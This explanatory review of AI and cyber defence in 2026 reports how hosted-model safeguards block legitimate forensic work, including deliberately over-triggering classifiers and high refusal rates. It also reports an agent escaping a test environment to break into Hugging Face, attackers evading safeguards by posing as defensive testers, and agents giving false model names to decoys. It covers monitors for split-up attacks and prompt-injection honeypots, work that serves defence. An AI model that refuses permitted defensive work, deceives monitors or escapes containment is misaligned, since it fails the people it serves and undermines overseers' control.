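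*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Neither the range results nor the published intrusions establish that date. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so the agency may have better evidence that outsiders can't check.

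Sceptics have questioned both the capability and the threat, and some thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI replied that these sceptics had been describing an earlier version of the model than the one AISI tested in April, so they weren't necessarily wrong. After Zero Energy, it is much harder to argue that the best models can't carry out a complex intrusion by themselves.

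Doubts about how much attackers have gained so far are better founded. Kevin Beaumont observed in 2025 that criminals mostly got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and this still fits the NCSC's account of the attacks it saw a year later. But there are signs of change outside the NCSC's reports. For example, Google found that attackers exploited more flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025, although AI is only one possible cause.

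Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders for now. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably increase while automated defences struggle to keep up.

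## Why defenders turn to open-weight models

Hugging Face first used frontier models from commercial providers to investigate the July 2026 break-in. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards couldn't tell attackers from people responding to an attack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

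Agents using GLM-5.2 analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

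The time saved mainly supports using AI in forensic work, since a hosted model might have been just as fast if it had accepted the logs. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because its business depends on people sharing them. The Stack reported that the company didn't say which hosted models it had tried, so others can't easily check how those models handle similar material.

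### When safeguards block defenders

Other defenders had the same problem. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its author asked Claude Code in May 2026 to explain malware aimed at Claude Code users. Claude Code refused and linked to a form where security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

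Providers know that their safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can do this. When Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models at the end of June, it said in a statement quoted by The Stack that it had deliberately set its classifiers to trigger "on a set of requests that we know are likely benign".

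Anthropic has a reason not to trust everyone who claims to be a defender. The people behind GTG-1002 got Claude's help by pretending to do defensive security testing, so a provider that accepts every such claim will also help attackers.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can block many requests from defenders. Suppose defenders send a provider 9,900 requests containing attack code in a month, and attackers send 100. If the classifier blocks 95 percent of the attackers' requests and only 10 percent of the defenders', it stops 95 requests from attackers and 990 from defenders. A more lenient setting would help the defenders but let more attackers through. The provider can't easily avoid this trade-off by examining the requests more closely, because both groups may send exactly the same code.

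Open-weight models can also refuse tasks. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering software, though this hardly affected the results. But the larger OpenAI model in New York University's ransomware experiment, also open-weight, often refused to extract sensitive files. Defenders should test a model on realistic attack data before relying on it.

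According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the company's ordinary models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. The blocks mostly affect people who work with live malware or need to test whether an exploit works, so many defenders don't need an open-weight model to avoid them.

### Keeping the evidence in-house

Logs from a break-in may contain passwords, customer records and details of weaknesses the victim hasn't fixed. If investigators send these logs to a hosted model, the provider may keep a copy. Hugging Face also didn't know at first who had attacked it, and if it had sent its logs to OpenAI, it would have given the evidence to the company whose agents were responsible.

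Vetted access doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Unless they already have an exemption, participants in Anthropic's programme must let the company retain their data so it can look for misuse. The June 2026 rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* don't include zero data retention by default either. Anthropic is working on a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but it isn't generally available yet.

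An open-weight model keeps data private only if the defender runs the model itself. A company that uses GLM-5.2 through an online service still has to trust another company with its data.

The benefit also depends on the data. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the credentials the agents had stolen, so a leaked copy would soon have been useless, but a company can't replace its customers' medical records. A hosted model may add little risk if the logs contain nothing irreplaceable, or if they are already stored with the cloud company that offers the model.

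### A model that stays the same

Researchers who test defences need others to be able to repeat their experiments. Providers change and withdraw hosted models, but they can't do either to a copy of an open-weight model that researchers have saved. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* reports that OpenAI will retire its GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview model on 1 February 2027, after which outsiders won't be able to rerun experiments that used it.

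A hosted model can also become unavailable suddenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A researcher who tested Fable on security tasks in early June and again in July might therefore have got different results.

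Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several ways for countries to protect themselves against such a cut-off. They warn that China could restrict its companies' future models as well. China couldn't take back copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, but those copies would gradually fall behind newer models. They also think the danger of losing access lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

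Keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same results, because a model's answers vary by chance and its performance also depends on the agent framework around it. Researchers also can't use open-weight models to find out what the strongest models can do, because the strongest models are hosted.

Some research is impossible without access to a model's weights. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, altered the weights of eight open models to see whether the models could be made less useful to people who strip out their safeguards. AISI says some of its work on model transparency also requires access to weights. This access matters much less to incident responders, who normally need only a model's answers, so in this respect a hosted model would serve them just as well.

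### What an open model costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to rent than closed ones. AISI compared the cost of running several models on one of its cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per run (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

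DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap to run on that range but did poorly, so a fairer comparison covers only the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These prices don't apply to a company that follows Hugging Face's advice and runs the model itself. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A company that spent $40,000 on suitable machines to avoid paying $85 a run for a hosted model would need about 470 runs to recover the money, not counting electricity or staff. That could make sense for a security firm that investigates break-ins every week, but a small company that has one serious incident in five years would do better to use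 a hosted model.

Smaller companies quickly saw the problem. In the comments under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader asked whether a much smaller open model would be good enough. Another replied that four compact AI workstations could run GLM-5.2, but neither gave test results. Price may also matter less for defenders who qualify for help from a provider, such as the $1 billion in credits OpenAI offers on its *Daybreak* page.

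### The same weights serve attackers

Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards to copies people already have.

The safeguards trained into the model itself don't last long either. Russinovich reports that copies altered to remove refusals appear within days of release for essentially every popular open model. For some models, attackers may not need these copies. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechInformed reports that the company later released the weights. NIST found in tests that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

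Russinovich tried to make models less useful once their refusals were removed, rather than make the refusals harder to remove. He trained eight models to behave normally until someone removed their refusals, and then to give convincing answers with a serious mistake in them. The method met his criteria in seven of the models. After an attack on their safeguards, 51 to 90 percent of those models' answers to dangerous questions had a fatal flaw.

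He tested this on chemical and biological hazards, where finding out that an answer is wrong can take a lot of time and money. It would probably help less against hackers, who can often run code and see at once whether it works. It could also hurt defenders, because someone who used a stripped model to analyse malware might get a convincing but false explanation.

Open-weight models also lack outside supervision. Nobody else can see what a defender's agent is doing, as is also true for criminals who run their own models. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident states that its product safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched those safeguards off, so this is only the company's own judgement. If it is right, a defender who runs powerful agents on an open-weight model needs to build a similar check or go without one.

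Most of these are arguments against releasing a powerful model's weights, and they are much weaker as arguments against using a model that anyone can already download. Attackers had the same options whether or not Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2. Demand from defenders could still encourage companies to release more such models. Defenders who depend on open weights also have a reason to oppose the kind of regulation that LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking.

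### How far open models trail

AISI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. It takes a new open-weight model, looks for an earlier hosted model that performed about as well, and counts the time between their releases.

On 70 short tasks that each test a particular security skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

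The gap seems to have narrowed, but the comparison ends just before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models by some of the largest margins AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. An open model that first matched Mythos Preview in December 2026 would be eight months behind.

Kimi K3 outperforms GLM-5.2 but trails the strongest models. In NIST's July assessment with AISI, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, while the strongest hosted models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

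Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so in April, so the gap between first successes was only about three months. But the two most reliable hosted models succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. A defender who has to analyse an attack immediately needs a model that works most of the time, although an attacker who can keep trying may care mostly about the first success.

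Hosted models have improved a lot since July. GPT-6 Astra's reported 100 percent on ExploitBench in September is more than three times Kimi K3's score, although different testers may have used different setups. The July measurements are therefore a poor estimate of the gap in December.

They are also only partly relevant to defence. Some of AISI's short tasks test skills that defenders use too, such as taking malware apart. But finding the important events in 17,000 log entries is a different job from attacking a network, and Hugging Face found GLM-5.2 good enough for it. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models. A defender who can't do that may get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from a hosted model that refuses the request.

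### Vetted access

Providers have responded by relaxing their safeguards for vetted defenders. AISI argues that the gap between hosted and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders can use that time only if they have access to the best hosted models for security work.

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table shows their tiers.

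| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, reviewing code and testing fixes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Vulnerability research, testing exploits and authorised attacks |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
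| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and developing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

The work Hugging Face did in July falls under Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. Both companies check applicants' identities. Anthropic also requires multi-factor authentication and frequent replacement of access keys, and the higher tiers have further requirements, including background checks on staff. Those background checks are a sensible precaution because North Korean workers have been getting technical jobs under false names.

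Even approved defenders have some requests refused. OpenAI uses separate systems to screen requests and also trains the model itself to refuse some of them. Blue removes the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals in place. On a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent normally and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Red users, complied with 95.0 percent.

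Blue may still be useful despite those figures. OpenAI chose requests close to what an attacker would ask for, and says Blue is enough for most defenders. Hugging Face blamed the providers' guardrails for blocking its logs, so removing the screening might well have been enough. But OpenAI's current rules keep the standard safeguards on Astra even for Blue users, so those users don't have full use of OpenAI's strongest general models.

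Hosted models are worth the trouble for some work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web programs, and Google fixed the problem. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, the firm that helped AISI build Zero Energy, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but AISI's results also suggest that the best hosted models are better at finding and exploiting flaws than any model a defender can download.

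OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited access to a small number of approved customers because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue.

Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal, because an attacker using one would get a strong model with weaker safeguards and would look like a defender. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic limits access keys to seven days and will stop allowing them for Defense Access on 15 December. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's access key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have prevented this unless the thief could also steal the replacement keys.

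### Getting access during an incident

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The October version of its rules listed seven business days. For Red Team Access, it aims to decide within two weeks but says that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It has no target for Specialized Access applications, which it reviews with the US government. OpenAI promised a review in its June rules but set no deadline.

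Two days is fast for an identity check, but the agents in the July break-in spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's analysis with GLM-5.2 also took hours, so a company that applied to Anthropic on discovering a similar break-in could finish the analysis with an open model before getting a reply. The company might also struggle to vouch for its security controls while an intruder was using its passwords.

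Calling in an outside security firm could take longer. Anthropic's tiers cover work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use Claude for clients must apply again after joining the programme. Anthropic aims to answer these second applications in about a week. A victim can avoid the wait by hiring a firm that already has approval. OpenAI's June rules barred using its programme for customers, but in August OpenAI expanded a scheme that lets security companies build its cyber models into their products and services (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

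OpenAI can act faster when it wants to. A day after tracing the July attack to its own agents, it announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Few victims can expect access that quickly, and Hugging Face had already started its forensic work with open models by then.

Defenders can avoid most of these delays by preparing in advance, whether they apply for access or install and test an open-weight model. But some applicants may not get approval. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic can also withdraw access later. A hospital refused because of concerns about its government may face the same attackers as one in California, and an open-weight model could be the best model it can get.

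## Defensive research built on reported attacks

Researchers use reported attacks to design and test defences. GTG-1002, for example, spread its work over many accounts, each handling only a harmless-looking piece. Researchers who want a monitor to connect such pieces automatically can't get the records of the attack, so they build a safe imitation, mix it with ordinary use and measure how much of it the monitor catches.

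*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) builds on Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. Its simulated attackers solve hacking puzzles instead of breaking into companies. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, plans the work and assigns parts of it to copies of a hosted model, GPT-5.2, under separate accounts. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard puzzles, but it solved 37 to 40 percent when it could direct GPT-5.2. The monitor has access only to GPT-5.2's share of the work, as the provider of a hosted model would in a real attack of this kind.

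A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built scores each request for suspicion and groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. This method caught attacks about 30 percent earlier and caused almost no delay for 99 percent of the traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, which large providers have in great volume.

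*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that lists what each user has obtained so far, such as a fake login page or code for sending emails, and flags the user when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. The researchers tested imitation attacks on nine hosted models. They cite threat reports in which attackers used several accounts, sessions or models, but they built the detector on the assumption that an attacker stays on one account.

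That assumption matters because, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, if a service can't tell which accounts belong together and attackers can keep retrying, no monitor that relies on the requests alone can reliably stop such attacks without also blocking many ordinary users.

### FragBench's detector

Mehta and colleagues built FragBench from the 24 campaigns they had graded for evidence of AI use. Most of the campaigns come from reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each campaign, the researchers wrote a request to carry out the attack, used a model to split it into 4 to 16 smaller requests, and made 100 variations. Agents then carried out the requests in a closed test environment with mock targets. The researchers mainly used hosted Claude models and also tried the open-weight Llama Guard 4 as a safety filter.

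A filter that checks requests one at a time is nearly useless on this data, because Mehta and colleagues kept only requests that had passed such a filter. Their detector instead connects related activity in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Each point is an agent's use of a tool or the result. A line joins two points if, for example, they come from the same session, mention the same file or web address, or contain very similar text. The detector groups connected points into chains, and a trained classifier estimates how likely each point is to belong to an attack.

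Mehta and colleagues compared seven classifiers, four of which were neural networks designed for graphs. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, with 1 being perfect. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged events that really belong to attacks, and recall is the share of attack events that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low when attacks are rare.

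The F1 score depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test data. When Mehta and colleagues compared the events from one campaign with all the harmless events, the best F1 was 0.81 for GTG-1002 and 0.06 for Operation Dream Job, a small campaign. The detector classified about 95 percent of all events correctly for both campaigns, but Operation Dream Job had so few attack events that false alarms far outnumbered them.

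These results imply that the best classifier wrongly flagged about 5 percent of harmless events, and that more than half the events in the combined test came from attacks. The table shows how a detector with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would perform if attacks were much rarer.

| | Half of events are attacks | One event in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
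| Harmless events | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Attack events flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless events flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Judging whole chains wouldn't necessarily reduce false alarms, because FragBench scores each chain by its most suspicious event. If false alarms were independent, a harmless chain of 20 events would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one.

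The harmless data is another reason for doubt, because the classifier may have learned to tell real logs from invented ones. The attack logs came from agents using real tools in the test environment, but no agent carried out the harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up those logs, including the contents of files.

Mehta and colleagues had already found one such problem. In their first version, each harmless session stood alone, which made the attacks almost trivial to spot. They then created chains of harmless sessions and matched the typical amount of text to that in the attacks. But the harmless chains had 7 to 14 parts and the attacks had 4 to 16, so some attacks could still be identified by length alone. They acknowledge that other differences may remain.

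The connections between attack sessions may also be too clear. The researchers often made the split attacks work by having one session save its results in a file for the next, and the detector looks for shared files. The training data almost certainly included other variations of the same campaigns, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new one.

FragBench shows that sessions can contain evidence of an attack that no single request reveals. To find out how useful the detector would be in practice, researchers would need to run harmless tasks through the same test environment, keep whole campaigns out of the training data, and use a realistic proportion of attacks.

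### Decoys for attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. It can catch agents running on any model, including open-weight models that no provider monitors.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for signs that AI agents were attacking systems at all, rather than following up a reported attack. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions for language models, a technique called prompt injection. A simple automated program would ignore the instructions and a person would need time to read them, so a visitor that followed them within about 1.7 seconds was probably an AI agent. The researchers set this threshold by testing agents that used GPT-4o, a hosted model.

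In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 possible AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds to respond, so it may have been a person. The servers would also have missed any agent that ignored the hidden instructions, and they imitated only one type of remote login service. These counts are a useful record of how rarely agents appeared in late 2024, but they are almost no help in judging how often agents appear in 2026.

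Prompt injection has also become less useful for this purpose. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found it unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. It can also alert the agent to the trap. Their own decoys offer something an attacker would want, such as passwords, but first require the agent to name its model and write short explanations. The paper was partly a response to a case in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified an attacker's model and agent framework only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs.

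Agents often gave their model's real name, but nearly a third of the runs included at least one false name. In one run, an agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names. If the decoy gets no believable name, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model about 90 percent of the time among 15 candidates, most of them hosted. A separate test identified the right one of four agent frameworks 92 percent of the time. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became unreliable but the writing still gave useful clues.

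This is better evidence of which model an attacker used than the style of a finished program, because the defender chooses what the agent has to write. It could have helped in a case like Hugging Face's, where the company spent days without knowing whose models had attacked it. But identifying the model doesn't identify who is running it, and the accuracy figures apply only to models and frameworks like those in the tests.

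In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to protect a real system. They started with ARTEX, an agent framework that Google and Microsoft had reported in real intrusions, so they could test their defence against the actual tool instead of an imitation. They ran ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash through DeepSeek's hosted service, and also tested an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, another hosted model.

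Before an attack, two agents running on Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predict where attackers will strike, and plan decoy pages and credentials. During the attack, an ordinary program watches for visitors who use the decoys or attack the predicted weak points, and sends everything they do next to an isolated copy of the application. The attack may still succeed there, but it can't reach the real application.

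| Attacker | Test applications | Real application compromised, no decoys | Real application compromised, with decoys | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last row is the fairest test because the researchers had developed the defence using the first 40 applications. In the second row, only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the decoys were valid. None of the 51 valid runs in these two rows succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

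Roh and colleagues also tried a version in which a model added new decoys during the attack, but found no significant improvement. Across both versions, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly identified something else as a decoy. False findings like these would add to the checking that GTG-1002's operators already had to do.

The defence depends on recognising an attacker early and continuing to do so. That was easy in the tests, where each attacker always counted as a single visitor. If the program mistook a real customer for an attacker, the customer would be stuck in a fake application. This never happened to the harmless visitor in the tests, but that was a program that only followed links.

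Roh and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply blocking attackers. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) argue that a clear refusal helps an automated attacker learn what to change, while a misleading answer doesn't. Their experiments involved tools that search for jailbreaks, so the results only indirectly support using decoys against intruders.

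### The argument for training agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that researchers should develop better attacking agents themselves. It is a position paper and reports no model experiments of its own.

Zhuo and colleagues first argue that because skilled attackers are scarce, they have had to concentrate on valuable targets or use crude tools against thousands of others. Agents make it affordable to tailor an attack to a small target, and an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues cite GTG-1002 in support, and later reported cases, such as GTG-50020's campaign against AI companies, strengthen their argument.

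They consider the objection that criminals might avoid agents because agents are unreliable, and reply that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once these became cheap enough. This reply was partly a prediction in February 2026, but Google and Anthropic have since reported several groups using agents.

They argue that safeguards can't prevent such attacks, because attackers can run open-weight models and train them not to refuse. This is true, but safeguards on the best hosted models still give defenders some time while open-weight models catch up.

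The most debatable step is training new attackers. Zhuo and colleagues argue that tools for finding flaws can't predict how attackers will use those flaws, so defenders need agents that carry out complete attacks in controlled settings. Roh and colleagues' results support testing defences this way, but the team didn't have to train a stronger attacker, because they used a framework that criminals already had and models that anyone could pay to use.

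General-purpose models have also improved a great deal since February. Zhuo and colleagues listed a best result of 12.5 percent on CVE-Bench, a test that uses known flaws in web applications. When there were no decoys, Opus 4.8 compromised 65 percent of the CVE-Bench applications that Roh and colleagues used, though the set-ups may have differed. Researchers who can use such models have less need to train specialized ones, except to learn about attacks that criminals can't yet carry out.

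### Leaks and misuse

An attacking agent could escape from a laboratory, or someone could steal it. Zhuo and colleagues therefore propose confining such agents to isolated cyber ranges that record everything they do. They would use what the agents learn there to help train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those defensive agents.

Five months after they proposed this, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Isolation can still work, but a laboratory can't assume it will. The proposal would be more convincing if it required outsiders to test the isolation before a laboratory put a powerful agent inside.

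Publishing the research creates a different risk because attackers can use it too. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that even a small, unoriginal improvement can matter if it makes attacks cheaper. In research on dangerous germs, they note, the expense of a laboratory limits who can misuse the results, but software costs almost nothing to copy. Requiring a person to approve each step doesn't prevent misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack.

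ARTEX shows how quickly attackers can adopt a tool built for penetration testing. Its author released it as open source in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. The author withdrew it in October, but others, including Roh and colleagues, kept their copies.

Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards assess especially dangerous research before publication, as some already do in the life sciences. They also describe how restrictions can backfire. In 2013, an international agreement on export controls began to cover software for breaking into computers. The new rules hindered ordinary security work, such as reporting flaws across borders, and governments narrowed them after protests.

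Tiered release is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Zhuo and colleagues propose testing each version of an attacking agent and using the results to decide who may have it and where it may run. Mehta and colleagues already tier access to their FragBench data. Anyone can download the basic campaigns, their variations and the harmless sessions, but only vetted researchers can get the versions that the team refined to pass safety filters. Roh and colleagues plan to publish their test applications, decoy plans and results but withhold the working exploits and the attackers' full transcripts.

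Tiered release works best if the restricted part is hard to recreate and most defenders don't need it. Mehta and colleagues argue that their dataset only recreates well-publicised attacks. This is a good reason to publish the basic campaigns but not the refined versions, which aren't in any incident report. However, researchers who can't get the refined data can't fully check the results or test new detectors on the hardest cases.

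### What thin reports cost researchers

Many of these studies depend on what companies choose to publish. According to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of AI's use in threat intelligence, the evidence behind threat reports almost never becomes public. The review replayed five real campaigns, each with 10 to 22 steps on 4 to 8 computers, and recorded the network traffic. This was possible because The DFIR Report, which publishes accounts of intrusions, had described each campaign in detail.

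Public incident databases provide little detail. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that most entries in the AI Incident Database contain only basic fields, such as a title, a date and a short description.

Mehta and colleagues had much less detail for many of their campaigns. They left out anything they couldn't easily describe to a single agent, and they decided in advance how to divide each attack, although they expect a real attacker would decide this during the attack. A second researcher checked each reconstruction against the original report, which could catch misreadings but not omissions or errors in the report itself.

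The two teams that imitated GTG-1002 had to fill in much of the attack themselves. Brown and colleagues kept the division of work among accounts but replaced the victims with puzzles, while Mehta and colleagues kept more of the attack's stages but invented the individual requests. Neither team could reproduce the real timing, which Anthropic had used as evidence of autonomy. A detector's performance on the two imitations therefore may not predict whether it would catch the original attack.

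Anthropic could find out by running these detectors on its own records. It could also let vetted researchers run them without publishing the records, much as OpenAI opened its records to METR after the Hugging Face break-in.
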